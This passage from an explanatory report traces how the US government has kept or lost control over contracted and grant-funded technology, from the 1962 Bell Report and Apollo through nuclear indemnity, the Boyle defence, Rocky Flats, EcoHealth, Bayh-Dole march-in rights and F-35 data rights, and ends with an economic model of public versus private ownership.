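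By 1962, according to the Bureau of the Budget, officials widely accepted that a firm advising the government on a system should not later seek a contract to develop or supply a major part of it. The bureau did not think that using a non-profit adviser fully solved this conflict of interest. A non-profit's managers also want their organisation to survive, which gives them a reason to recommend more work.

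Both models produced missiles that flew, and it is difficult to say which produced better ones. Politics settled much of the contest. In November 1956 the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, gave the Air Force responsibility for operating land-based missiles with a range of more than 200 miles. The Army had developed Jupiter but could no longer deploy it. In 1960 von Braun's team moved to NASA, the civilian space agency. Under the arsenal model, the Army had engineers who could check a contractor's work, but it had fewer industrial allies than the Air Force.

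### Eisenhower's two warnings

President Eisenhower gave his farewell address on January 17, 1961, after eight years in which this system had grown quickly. His better-known warning was that the "military-industrial complex", the combination of a large permanent military establishment and a large arms industry, could gain "unwarranted influence" over government, even without seeking it. He accepted that the country needed both the military establishment and the industry.

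Eisenhower's other warning was about research. He said that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". He also worried that the government could dominate scholars through its funding of universities, where "a government contract becomes virtually a substitute for intellectual curiosity".

Both warnings could come true without contractors having any formal power to make decisions. A company can lobby for a weapon that officials then order, and a scientist can frame the options so that only one looks sensible. Some firms had good reason to seek this influence because they depended on military sales. According to the Bell Report, these sales made up 99.2% of the 1958 business of the Martin Company, an aircraft and missile maker, but 5% of General Motors'. Cancelling a programme could threaten the survival of a firm like Martin. Such companies also had strong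 reasons to seek research contracts, which put them in line for later production orders.

### The Bell Report on what officials must keep

President Kennedy asked for the Bell Report in July 1961 and received it the following April. The Bureau of the Budget and the agencies that helped it sent questionnaires to ten federal agencies and 71 government, university and contractor sites, and interviewed people at 28 sites. Federal research and development spending had passed $10 billion a year, and organisations outside the government were doing about 80% of the work. The economist Wassily Leontief estimated that private firms under contract did about two-thirds of publicly financed research in fiscal 1962, and universities and other non-profits about a tenth.

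The bureau concluded that the increase in contracting had damaged the government's own ability to do research. Contractors paid better, offered better facilities and often got the more interesting assignments. Government laboratories had to evaluate contractors' work without extra staff. Contractors' scientists could sometimes advise senior officials directly when the government's own scientists could not. The bureau was also concerned that the government was hiring contractors instead of fixing its own problems.

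The abridged version of the report that NASA later reprinted doesn't support this finding with any measure of competence before and after the growth in contracting. The agency heads who signed the report also wanted Congress to raise federal salaries, and a loss of talent was a good argument for doing so. But their agencies awarded most of the contracts, and they recommended continuing to rely on outsiders, so they had little reason to exaggerate the harm contracting did. The Defense Science Board (1962), which advised the Pentagon, studied the military's laboratories that September and agreed with most of the bureau's conclusions.

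The bureau called it "axiomatic" that full-time officials answerable to the president and Congress must decide what work to do, when, by whom and at what cost, and must be able to supervise the work and evaluate the results. It admitted that the line between officials' decisions and contractors' work was hard to draw in practice. It said that the government, particularly the Defense Department, had sometimes come "dangerously close" to letting contractors' employees make decisions that belonged to top officials. The 2011 policy on inherently governmental functions reserves many of the same decisions for officials.

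The report gave as much attention to whether officials could use these powers well. It said the government had to be a "sophisticated buyer" that knows what it wants and how to get it. Without enough technical knowledge inside government, outside advisers would in effect make the decisions. The bureau added that an agency might have a good reason for each contract it signs and still find that together they have eroded its ability to manage its own programmes, a problem that a rule about individual tasks cannot address.

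The bureau therefore recommended that agencies do feasibility studies and write realistic specifications before asking companies for proposals. It also recommended that they give their own laboratories more challenging work and give laboratory directors more control over money and staff. It wanted fixed-price contracts, which set the sum in advance, to replace cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts where possible, mostly for late-stage development, testing and services. Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts gave companies little reason to save money, and might even give them a reason to spend more if officials were pressing for speed.

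Kennedy approved the report and sent it to agency heads for action. His *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (Kennedy, 1962) urged Congress to bring federal pay closer to private pay, and Congress adopted that principle in October. GAO estimated that federal research and development spending would reach $17.3 billion in 1969, with about the same proportion going to outside organisations as in 1962. This was consistent with the report, which had never recommended less contracting. Forty years later, Guttman thought the problems it warned of had nonetheless occurred. He blamed limits on the number of federal employees, which both parties supported. When Congress created a new programme but agencies could not hire people to run it, they used contractors.

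### Apollo as a test of the rule

NASA was a good test of whether a government could contract out most of the work on a technology and still steer it. Its administrator, James Webb, had signed the Bell Report. During the 1960s NASA spent roughly 80% to 90% of its budget on contracts. At the peak of Apollo, about 377,000 contractor employees and 36,000 civil servants worked on NASA's programmes.

NASA described its philosophy as limiting its own activity, apart from a relatively small amount of research, to supervising, integrating and administering contracts. According to NASA (1960), it hired the management consultants McKinsey in 1960 to study how it should use industry and its own research staff.

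NASA also did some of the building itself. Von Braun's team became the core of the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the Saturn rockets. American Spacecraft's *Managing Saturn* explains that the Army had previously provided much of the team's administrative support, so Marshall had to build up its own contracting staff. Marshall also kept some of the arsenal's practices, and its workers assembled the first two flight versions of the Saturn V's huge first stage before Boeing took over production. As Boeing's customer, Marshall therefore knew from experience how difficult the stage was to build.

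NASA borrowed managers as well. American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* describes how NASA brought in Major General Samuel Phillips, who had run the Air Force's Minuteman missile programme, to oversee Apollo. In early 1963 NASA had 94 military officers on loan, more than half of them from the Air Force. The loans gave it experienced people quickly, but it could not always keep them. Albert Siepert, a NASA official, complained to Webb that the Army wanted back two officers who had become key figures at the launch centre in Florida.

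NASA made the largest technical decision itself. In 1962 it chose to send a small craft down to the moon from a mother ship in lunar orbit, an approach that John Houbolt, a NASA engineer, had championed. It hired Grumman to build the lander only after making that choice. The president had set the goal, NASA officials had settled the basic design, and companies competed to carry it out. This division of responsibility is close to what the Bell Report recommended.

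Inspection worked less well. In late 1965 Phillips led a team to North American Aviation, which was building the Apollo command module and one of the Saturn V's stages. He found serious problems with its management, costs, schedule and quality, and sent the company a harsh review. NASA kept the contractor and pressed it to improve. On January 27, 1967, a fire in a command module during a ground test killed three astronauts. Investigators found faults including the contractor's poor workmanship and NASA's failure to recognise how dangerous a test in pure oxygen could be. NASA had enough expertise to discover that its contractor was in trouble, but neither organisation had dealt with this hazard. Congress learned of Phillips's review only after the fire.

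Members of Congress had already been asking how NASA could be sure of managing its contractors instead of becoming their captive. The worry was reasonable, because NASA also hired companies to do some of the supervising. Bellcomm, which AT&T created at NASA's request in 1962, provided systems engineering to NASA headquarters. After the fire, NASA hired Boeing to help check how the parts of the rocket and spacecraft fitted together, even though Boeing was building one of those parts.

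Contractors also filled ordinary jobs inside NASA's centres. When Marshall laid off federal employees, some of them sued, arguing that NASA was using contractors as if they were civil servants. Guttman reports that the appeals court sided with NASA. The court found it unsurprising that service contracts had become "a way of life" at Marshall, because Congress had given NASA an enormous task while a ceiling limited its federal staff.

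The government still had the power to end Apollo. As its budget shrank in 1970, NASA cancelled three planned moon landings, and Apollo 17 made the final landing in December 1972. The companies that built the rockets and spacecraft had no other customer for moon missions, so none could continue on their own once NASA stopped paying.

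## 1957 to 2026: who answers for dangerous work done by contractors and grantees

When DuPont agreed to make plutonium during World War II, the government promised to cover its losses "for any cause whatsoever", according to The Aerospace Corporation's *Authority Review* (1985). A serious nuclear accident could cost more than the company running the plant was worth. The same problem arose again in the 1950s, when the government wanted electricity companies to build reactors.

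Congress and the courts have since given firms two main kinds of protection. Under an indemnity, an injured person can still claim compensation, but the government pays the firm's bill. A legal defence may leave the injured person with no claim against the firm.

### Who pays for a nuclear accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability to the public for an accident and provides a way to pay claims up to that cap. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the cap helped encourage private investment in nuclear power. In 2024 Congress extended the act to cover reactors licensed through the end of 2065.

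For an accident at a large commercial reactor, the money comes in this order, with figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025):

1. The plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million.
2. The owners of all 95 large reactors share the next part equally, up to $158.0 million per reactor, or $165.9 million with a surcharge.
3. Above a total of about $16.3 billion, the industry owes nothing more. Congress decides whether to pay the rest and where to find the money.

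If an accident caused $6 billion of damage, the insurer would pay $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors would owe about $58 million for each reactor. Owners need not pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the money could take three years. The charge for the reactor that failed would be the same as for the other 94, although its owner may also have lost an expensive plant.

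In return, owners must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims do not have to prove that anybody was careless. But the cap could be far too low. The Congressional Research Service puts the limit for an accident involving three reactors at one site at $47.8 billion, while damages to the public from Japan's 2011 Fukushima disaster, which also involved three reactors, have exceeded $90 billion. No American accident has used up even the first layer. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which led to the most claims, cost about $71 million in damage payments.

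Companies and universities that run the Energy Department's nuclear sites have more protection than reactor owners. Their liability is limited to $16.6 billion per accident, and the department pays all of it, so they would owe victims nothing from their own funds.

The indemnity applies even if a contractor causes an accident through gross negligence or wilful misconduct, according to the Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act* (2023). It also protects anyone else who is legally liable for an accident arising from the department's work in the United States. In 2025 a federal appeals court read this protection broadly in a case brought by Cotter, a company that had handled radioactive waste without its own government contract. The department had opposed Cotter's claim, arguing that the company had acquired the waste for its own commercial use. The National Law Review's *Expanded Interpretation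 of Price-Anderson Act Is Another Positive Sign for Commercial Nuclear* described the decision as good for the nuclear industry.

In 1988 Congress required the department to include the indemnity in every contract that carried a risk of a nuclear accident. It also let the department fine these contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules, though fines on a non-profit contractor cannot exceed its fees for the year. The government therefore pays the victims but can still penalise the contractor, and prosecutors can charge employees and directors who knowingly and wilfully break the rules.

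### The Boyle defence

Military suppliers have a different protection, which comes from the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. A jury awarded him $725,000.

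By five votes to four, the Supreme Court created a defence for suppliers like Sikorsky and sent the case back to the appeals court to clarify whether the company had met its terms. Under this defence, state law cannot make a supplier pay for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

1. The government approved a reasonably precise specification for the equipment.
2. What the supplier delivered matched that specification.
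3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

Federal law already bars people from suing the government over many of its officials' policy judgements. The majority thought choosing a military design was one of these judgements, since it can mean trading safety against combat effectiveness. It saw little sense in protecting the choice when the government builds the equipment itself but not when it hires a company. It also expected suppliers to add the cost of lawsuits to their prices, so the government would end up paying anyway.

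The first two conditions are meant to ensure that an official considered the design feature in question. The third removes a reason for suppliers to hide risks.

Suppose an Army supply robot crushes a soldier because it has no collision sensor. Who answers for the accident depends on how the Army bought the robot.

| Condition | Robot built to the Army's specification | Warehouse robot ordered from a catalogue |
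|---|---|---|
| Government approved precise specifications | Yes. Army engineers approved drawings without a sensor, because its signal would give away the robot's position | No. The Army chose a model number, and no official considered the sensor |
| Product conformed to them | Yes, if the robot matches the drawings | It matches only the supplier's own design |
| Supplier warned of known dangers | Yes, if the supplier told the Army about the collision risk | Possibly, but a warning cannot make up for the missing approval |

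The first supplier has a defence, but the second probably does not. The Supreme Court gave a similar example, in which an officer orders stock helicopters by model number and their hatches happen to open outwards. The government has no significant interest in that feature, and there is no official judgement for the defence to protect. The argument about prices is weaker too, because a company that sells the same robot to warehouses already has to allow for lawsuits from its other customers.

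An order can also fall between these two cases. The Court described a contract that specifies how much cooling an air conditioner must provide but not how to build it. The manufacturer could add a safety feature required by state law without breaking the contract, so the defence would not normally apply. If the Army had the sensor removed from a catalogue robot, the supplier might have a defence for that change but not for faulty brakes it had designed alone.

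Justice William Brennan, dissenting, thought that the defence protected suppliers too easily even when the government had approved the design. Approval might be only a "rubber stamp" from an official who lacked the expertise to notice the defect. Such an official is like the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model. The majority considered a stricter rule, under which a supplier that had helped with the design would have to warn the government of its risks and of safer alternatives it reasonably knew about, but rejected it because it might discourage suppliers from helping with designs.

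The third condition covers only dangers the supplier knows about. It gives suppliers no reason to look for others, and a supplier that carelessly misses a defect can still use the defence. Brennan also questioned the argument about prices. If suppliers really pass on nearly all their legal costs, he wrote, the threat of a lawsuit should have little effect on what they do. That weakens the case for immunity, but also the claim that lawsuits would make these companies more careful.

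In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Supreme Court refused to extend the defence to contractors that disobey the government. The case concerned a suicide bombing that killed five people in 2016 at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan. The bomber worked there for a subcontractor of Fluor, a services company. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because it had not supervised him properly. Winston Hencely, a soldier permanently disabled by the explosion, sued the company.

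The Court held, six to three, that federal law did not block the claim, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that a trial could put wartime decisions before a jury, including the military's decision to let a former Taliban member work on the base. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) that Congress could still pass a law protecting such contractors, as it has for those involved in atomic weapons testing.

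### Rocky Flats

Price-Anderson and *Boyle* are about injuries to other people. The government can also punish a contractor directly, by cutting its fee or prosecuting it. It tried both at Rocky Flats, a government-owned plant near Denver that made plutonium triggers for nuclear weapons. Dow Chemical ran the plant until 1975, followed by Rockwell International until the end of 1989.

The government repaid Rockwell's costs under its contract and, from 1979, added a fee that depended on how well officials thought the company had performed. In May 1989 the manager of the Energy Department's Albuquerque office, which supervised the plant, decided that Rockwell should receive $5.2 million for running it from October 1988 through March 1989. By then the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency had been investigating the site for about two years.

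On June 6, about 70 of their agents searched the plant for evidence of environmental crimes by Rockwell and possibly by government officials, according to the Court of Federal Claims' *The Boeing Company v. The United States* (2007). An FBI agent had got in by offering to brief the staff on ecoterrorism, Young writes in *Fifty for 150* (2026). Agents also searched the Albuquerque office, the *Los Angeles Times* (1989) reported.

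The department's headquarters then took the manager off supervision of Rocky Flats and cut the fee to $2.7 million. He later testified that his staff had scored Rockwell too high on environment, safety and health. But the contract gave the fee decision to him, as the named official. In 2007 the court held that his superiors' decision to overrule him broke the contract, and it restored his original decision, according to Crowell & Moring's *Award Fee Determination Must Be Made By Designated Official*. The government had given up some of its power to penalise Rockwell when it agreed to those terms.

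In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanours under hazardous waste and clean water laws, and paid a fine of $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals. The fine was the largest for hazardous waste up to that time, but less than Rockwell had earned in performance bonuses, according to *Grand Illusions* (1997), an article from the Denver newspaper Westword.

The grand jury had wanted prosecutors to charge three department officials, five Rockwell employees, Rockwell itself and EG&G, the company that took over the plant. It accused the department and Rockwell's staff of "an ongoing criminal enterprise", according to the Associated Press' *Grand Jury's Accusations in A-Plant Case Released*. Special Grand Jury 89-2's *Colorado Federal District Court Report of the Federal District Special Grand Jury* (1992) also blamed Colorado's health department and the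 Environmental Protection Agency for poor oversight. Prosecutors had been negotiating a plea for nine months by the time the jurors decided whom to charge, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported.

Mike Norton, the US attorney in Colorado, said there was not enough evidence for the charges. Government lawyers also disputed some of the jury's claims, arguing for example that some of the contamination did not exceed federal standards. No court tested the jurors' accusations at a trial. But prosecutors accepted that a "prevailing DOE 'culture'" had allowed Rockwell's crimes. Both sides therefore thought the department had contributed to the problem, but they disagreed about whether any official had committed a crime that prosecutors could prove.

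A House subcommittee considered the plea deal too lenient and, according to *Report charges feds pulled punches on criminal probe*, also faulted the Energy Department for failing to control its contractors. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant* reported that the lead trial attorney in Denver had favoured a fine of $20 million to $30 million and guilty pleas from some individuals, while lawyers in Washington initially thought $1 million to $6 million might be enough. The subcommittee believed that weak past enforcement had helped Rockwell get better terms. The Justice Department replied in 1994 that the case was "not handled perfectly" but that prosecutors had used their discretion properly, according to The Washington Post's *Justice Dept. Replies to Criticism of Its Role in Rocky Flats A-Plant*.

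Landowners near the plant sued Rockwell and Dow in 1990, claiming that plutonium had reduced the value of their property. Associated Press (2016) reported that the companies settled in 2016 for $375 million, with $244 million from Rockwell and $131 million from Dow. The Treasury reimbursed the full amount under Price-Anderson, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama Administration Paid $375M Settlement to Dow, Boeing in Its Final Week*. The government also had to repay the companies' defence costs, as the Department of Energy's *Other Major Litigation of Direct Interest to DOE* explains.

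Besides the fine, Rockwell itself had to pay about $4.2 million after losing a civil case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money it paid on false claims. The two penalties together came to roughly 6% of what the Treasury paid for the landowners' settlement. The Department of Energy and its contractor finished cleaning up the site in 2005, which cost another $7 billion.

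### Whether indemnity makes firms less careful

The best evidence that some indemnity is necessary comes from the insurance industry. American Nuclear Insurers, a group of private insurance companies, told the Energy Department that it had "routinely declined requests" to cover the department's contractors. In 1998 it had estimated that it could offer at most $200 million of cover at the contractors' sites, about 2% of the department's indemnity at the time. Insurers earn money by selling policies, so the group's refusal suggests that contractors could not buy enough protection privately.

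Contractors make a similar case, but they benefit from the indemnity. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021) argued that a large accident could bankrupt a company and leave injured people without compensation. Contractors also told the department that they might stop doing this work without the indemnity, though nobody has tested whether they would.

None of this shows that the protection has to cover wilful misconduct. The Department of Energy says another federal indemnity, for unusually hazardous defence work, excludes losses from gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The department considers that indemnity inadequate, partly because victims might go unpaid if the contractor had too little money. The government could avoid that by paying the victims in full and then recovering some of the money from a contractor that had acted wilfully.

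The opposing argument is that a firm has less reason to prevent an accident if somebody else will pay for it, which economists call moral hazard. Rocky Flats is consistent with this but is weak evidence that indemnity caused the violations. Price-Anderson did not cover the criminal fine, so Rockwell still had some financial reason to obey environmental law. The plant's secrecy and lax supervision could also explain the violations, and there was no similar weapons plant without an indemnity to compare it with. Congress had given the department power to fine indemnified contractors only a year before the raid, so Rockwell ran the plant mostly under the older rules.

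Contractors have protection beyond Price-Anderson. GAO found that the department repaid most of its contractors' legal costs in more than 2,100 cases between fiscal 1995 and mid-2001, although the rules excluded costs arising from wilful misconduct or bad faith. Rockwell recovered the cost of defending itself in an investigation that ended without charges, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Abraham v. Rockwell Int'l Corp* (2003). Repaying an innocent contractor is reasonable, but it means that the risk of legal bills often gives a firm little reason to be careful.

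The department believes indemnity improves safety because it attracts better contractors, all of whom must then accept its safety rules and fines. It says its contractors have a good record, and that it has paid less in claims since 1998 than insurance would probably have cost. But the department is judging its own system, and a couple of decades without a disaster are weak evidence about the risk of a very rare one. Even a small accident can be expensive. In 2019 a subcontractor at the University of Washington accidentally broke open a sealed radioactive source, and the release cost about $150 million.

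The evidence that firms need cover against a catastrophe is therefore stronger than the evidence that indemnity makes them careless, though no direct measurement of how indemnity affects the care firms take supports either claim. Fines and fee cuts could counter moral hazard, but only if officials notice the violations, and at Rocky Flats the officials closest to the contractor were about to reward it.

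### EcoHealth Alliance and oversight through a grant

The Energy Department generally does not indemnify grant recipients, because it has little involvement in their work. If a grant pays for risky research, the government's control over that research depends mostly on the grant's terms and on whether officials enforce them.

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, studied viruses that can spread from animals to people. In 2014 NIH began funding its research on bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth passed some of the money to partners, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH had no direct agreement with the institute, so it relied on EcoHealth to monitor the work there and obtain its records.

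In January 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, published an audit of three NIH awards to EcoHealth totalling about $8 million. EcoHealth had passed $1.8 million of that to eight other organisations. The audit dealt with oversight, not the origin of covid-19.

The inspector general found fault with both NIH and EcoHealth. NIH recognised that some of the research might be risky but did not refer it to the department for a special review. It relied instead on an added condition that EcoHealth stop work and report immediately if it got certain results. EcoHealth sent one annual progress report almost two years late, and NIH was slow to follow up. EcoHealth also could not obtain scientific records that NIH wanted from the Wuhan institute. NIH did not follow the proper procedure when it ended one of the grants in April 2020. The auditors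 also questioned about $89,000 of EcoHealth's spending, a small part of the problem.

In September 2023 the health department barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years. It suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024, and in January 2025 it barred the organisation and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years. EcoHealth had disputed the allegations and said it would contest them. These measures protect future public money, and the threat of losing funding may make other grantees more careful. But they came years after the missed report, too late to help officials supervise the research.

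### New rules for risky pathogen research

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy to replace the review system that NIH had not used for EcoHealth's work. Under the new policy, researchers and their institutions were to identify risky projects and send them for review starting on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, that called for a different policy within 120 days.

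The order required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries that lacked adequate oversight, and to suspend funding for it elsewhere until the new policy was ready. The term refers to work that could make a pathogen more dangerous or help it spread, with serious consequences for society. Grantees would have to certify that they took no part in such research in those countries. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

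The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy, so the suspension and agencies' own instructions applied instead of the 2024 rules. NIH told grantees to check their projects for research that might fall under the order. A few days before the order, it had announced that it would stop letting grantees pass money to foreign partners as EcoHealth had. Those partners would receive separate awards linked to the main grant, so NIH could track their money and deal with them directly.

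All these rules rely on the government's power to withhold money, so they have little effect on a laboratory that has never taken any. The order therefore also asked officials for a plan to oversee research that isn't federally funded, including proposals for new laws where existing powers were too weak.

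## 1980 to 2026: buying technology that the supplier owns

Control over a technology depends partly on who owns it after the research ends. Many of Vannevar Bush's wartime contractors kept their patents and gave the government a free licence. For decades afterwards, federal agencies followed different policies. In 1980 Congress adopted an arrangement close to Bush's for small businesses, universities and non-profit organisations.

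### The Bayh-Dole Act and the march-in power

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, other nonprofits and small businesses own the patents on inventions they make with federal money. The owner can sell products based on the invention or license the patent, and the government can use the invention for its own purposes without paying. Thomas (2016) writes in *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* that Congress was worried about how well publicly funded technology was reaching the market. President Reagan extended the policy to larger companies in 1983.

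The agency that funded the research also keeps a power called "march-in". It can require the owner to license the invention to another company, and can issue the licence itself if the owner refuses. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026) lists four grounds for doing so:

- The owner has not taken effective steps to put the invention to practical use, and is unlikely to do so within a reasonable time.
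- The owner and its licensees are not meeting a health or safety need.
- They are not meeting a requirement for public use in federal regulations.
- They have not kept to the act's rules on manufacturing in the United States.

Suppose a university invents a battery with Energy Department money and gives a company an exclusive licence, but the company never makes the battery. The department could use its march-in rights to license a rival.

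No agency has ever used the Bayh-Dole Act to force the owner of a federally funded invention to license it to others. GAO counted about a dozen requests since 1980, most from people who wanted cheaper drugs or other medical products, and agencies turned them all down. Several concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost up to $178,000 a year without insurance. The University of California did some of the underlying research with money from the health and defence departments. The act defines practical use to include making an invention's benefits available "on reasonable terms", and the petitioners argued that the price was unreasonable.

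NIH has taken the view that a high price is not enough reason to march in if patients can get the drug, according to the Congressional Research Service's *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act*. In 2023 the health department also objected that the proceedings would take too long, given how little time the Xtandi patents had left. A patent owner can also appeal to the Court of Federal Claims, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* explains.

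In December 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed guidance under the Bayh-Dole Act that would let agencies consider a product's price when deciding whether to require that a federally funded invention be licensed to other companies. About 91% of the 51,762 public comments supported it. Every university that commented opposed it, and opponents feared that companies would stop licensing university inventions or struggle to find investors. Two years later the institute had no date for finishing the guidance, because agencies could not agree. The guidance might not change much, since it would not bind agencies and most drugs have patents that the act does not cover.

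In 2025, the Commerce Department threatened to exercise march-in rights against Harvard University. GAO reported in February 2026 that no agency had exercised these rights. Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing software, called the department's letter the first use of the power, but the letter started a process and did not issue a licence.

March-in, the government's right to limit what owners do with publicly funded inventions, can have some effect even if agencies never use it. Several people told GAO that it gives agencies leverage over patent owners, and an owner who licenses an invention to avoid a dispute would leave little trace in the record. But after 45 years of refusals to use it, a drug company has little reason to fear march-in over its prices. The government has set such strict conditions for using the right that owners can mostly ignore it.

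### Data rights in defence contracts

A patent discloses how an invention works, but not the drawings, manuals and software that a mechanic needs to repair a particular aircraft. The contractor usually owns these, and the government gets a licence to use them. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) explains that the scope of the licence, or data rights, depends mainly on who paid to develop the item. The Pentagon's purchasing rules set standard tiers of data rights.

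| Data rights | Who usually paid for development | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | The government | Use the data for any purpose and share it with anyone |
| Government-purpose | The government and the contractor | Share the data with other firms for government work, but not for commercial use; after five years, unless the parties agree otherwise, the rights become unlimited |
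| Limited (technical data) or restricted (software) | The contractor | Use the data mainly inside the government; sharing it with another firm usually requires the contractor's permission |

Government-purpose rights to the drawings of a fuel pump, for example, would let the Air Force send those drawings to several companies and ask for bids on repairs. If the pump's maker had designed it with its own money, the Air Force would normally have only limited rights and might have to hire the maker for every repair, at the maker's price.

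The law makes an exception for data needed to operate, maintain or install equipment, or to train people to use it. The government has unlimited rights to this data no matter who paid for development, but the exception doesn't cover "detailed manufacturing or process data". The two categories can overlap. For instance, instructions for repairing a coating might reveal how the factory applies it. Officials told GAO that this overlap leads to disputes with contractors, and GAO asked Congress to clarify the law.

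A right to data is also of little use if nobody has ordered or checked the documents. Weapons programmes receive thousands of documents. For the F/A-18 fighter, two officials sampled 5% of the documents in each delivery and rejected the whole delivery if they found an error. They rejected 80% of deliveries for improper markings by the contractor. Officials on the Army's Stryker armoured vehicle programme were unsure whether anyone had reviewed everything they received.

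### The F-35 fighter

The F-35, built by Lockheed Martin, shows why these rights matter long after a government has bought a weapon. In 2023, GAO estimated the programme's lifetime cost at more than $1.7 trillion, about three-quarters of which ($1.3 trillion) was for operating and maintaining the aircraft. That work includes repairs, which require technical data.

In March 2023 about 55% of the F-35 fleet was fit to fly missions, and more than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair, according to Shephard Media's *GAO report reveals critical F-35 maintenance challenges impacting US fighter readiness*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that military depots could repair only 44 of the aircraft's 68 core components, and that the Pentagon did not expect them to be able to repair all 68 until 2027. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that prolonged negotiations over data rights could further delay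 the depots' work.

Two years later, the mechanics still lacked the technical data to repair serious corrosion without a contractor, and there were too few contractors to keep up with the work. The data Lockheed officially delivered was often out of date by the time programme officials reviewed it, so the government paid for access to Lockheed's own computer systems. GAO had recommended in 2014 that the programme write a plan for the intellectual property it needed, and the programme released one in July 2025.

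Data rights explain only part of this. GAO also blamed the Pentagon for giving depot funding too low a priority and for relying heavily on contractors. That reliance was partly deliberate, because the Pentagon used to prefer having manufacturers maintain its weapons, which made buying the data seem unnecessary.

Other weapons have similar problems. F/A-18 mechanics spent more than ten years trying to buy the rights to make a radio cable, and took cables from grounded aircraft in the meantime. When a crane motor failed on one of the Navy's Littoral Combat Ships, a repair firm would not replace it without the manufacturer present, so the ship waited two and a half weeks. GAO chose the five weapons in its 2025 audit partly because they had known data problems, so their problems may be worse than average. But in a Pentagon survey of more than 200 programmes, half reported gaps in data or rights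 that made it harder to hold competitions or do their own repairs.

The government has the most bargaining power before it chooses a supplier. The Army tried for years to get unlimited rights to the basic Stryker vehicle and failed. In 2024 it gave the manufacturer a support contract worth about $534 million over five years, without competition. But when it was buying a new gun system for the Stryker, the Army told bidders it would favour those offering more data rights, and it got a complete set of drawings and specifications. If the government asks for every right, companies may charge more for rights it never uses, or refuse to bid.

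### When private ownership is worth the loss of control

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, built an economic model of when a government should provide a service itself rather than hire a private supplier. Their main example was prisons, but they also applied the model to weapons.

The model starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything. A prison contract can set the number of guards, but it can't easily specify when a guard should use force. Whoever runs the service can therefore find changes that the contract neither requires nor forbids. In the model, public and private ownership differ mainly in who can approve those changes. By this definition, a company that has the right to run a government building can count as its owner.

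The manager of the service can put effort into two kinds of change:

- Spending effort *e* on cutting costs saves *c*(*e*) but reduces quality by an amount worth *b*(*e*).
- Spending effort *i* on improving quality produces a benefit of *β*(*i*), after subtracting the cost of making the improvement.

Society gains *c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*.

A private owner can cut costs without permission, so it keeps the whole saving and ignores the damage. It has to negotiate with the government to get paid for better quality, and the model assumes that they split the benefit equally. The owner therefore maximises

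*c*(*e*) + ½*β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*.

A public employee needs the government's approval for both kinds of change, so the damage from a cost cut counts against it. But the government could also take the employee's idea and hire someone else to carry it out. Only a fraction *λ* of the idea's value depends on keeping the employee, who gets half of that fraction. The employee maximises

(*λ*/2) × [*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*)] − *e* − *i*.

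Each manager adds effort until the reward for one more dollar of it falls to one dollar. In the table below, *c*′ is the extra saving from that dollar, *b*′ is the extra damage, and *β*′ is the extra quality benefit.

| | Cost-cutting stops when | Quality improvement stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | *c*′ − *b*′ = 1 | *β*′ = 1 |
| Private owner | *c*′ = 1 | ½*β*′ = 1 |
| Public employee | (*λ*/2)(*c*′ − *b*′) = 1 | (*λ*/2)*β*′ = 1 |

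The private owner cuts costs too far because it ignores *b*′, the marginal loss of quality from cost cutting, and it improves quality too little because it gets only half the benefit. The public employee does too little cost cutting and too little quality improvement.

Suppose a government needs someone to run a fleet of rescue helicopters. In millions of dollars, let *c*(*e*) = 20√*e* and *β*(*i*) = 20√*i*, and let *λ* = 0.5. The table compares a case where cost cuts do damage equal to a fifth of the savings with one where the damage equals four-fifths.

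| $ million | Private, little damage | Public, little damage | Private, heavy damage | Public, heavy damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost savings | 200 | 40 | 200 | 10 |
| Damage to quality | −40 | −8 | −160 | −8 |
| Effort spent cutting costs | −100 | −4 | −100 | −0.25 |
| Benefit from better quality | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Effort spent improving quality | −25 | −6.25 | −25 | −6.25 |
| Net gain | 135 | 71.75 | 15 | 45.5 |

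The private owner makes the same cuts whether they do little damage or heavy damage. Private ownership is better by about $63 million in the first case, and public ownership is better by about $30 million in the second. With these numbers, the two are equally good when the damage is about 63% of the savings.

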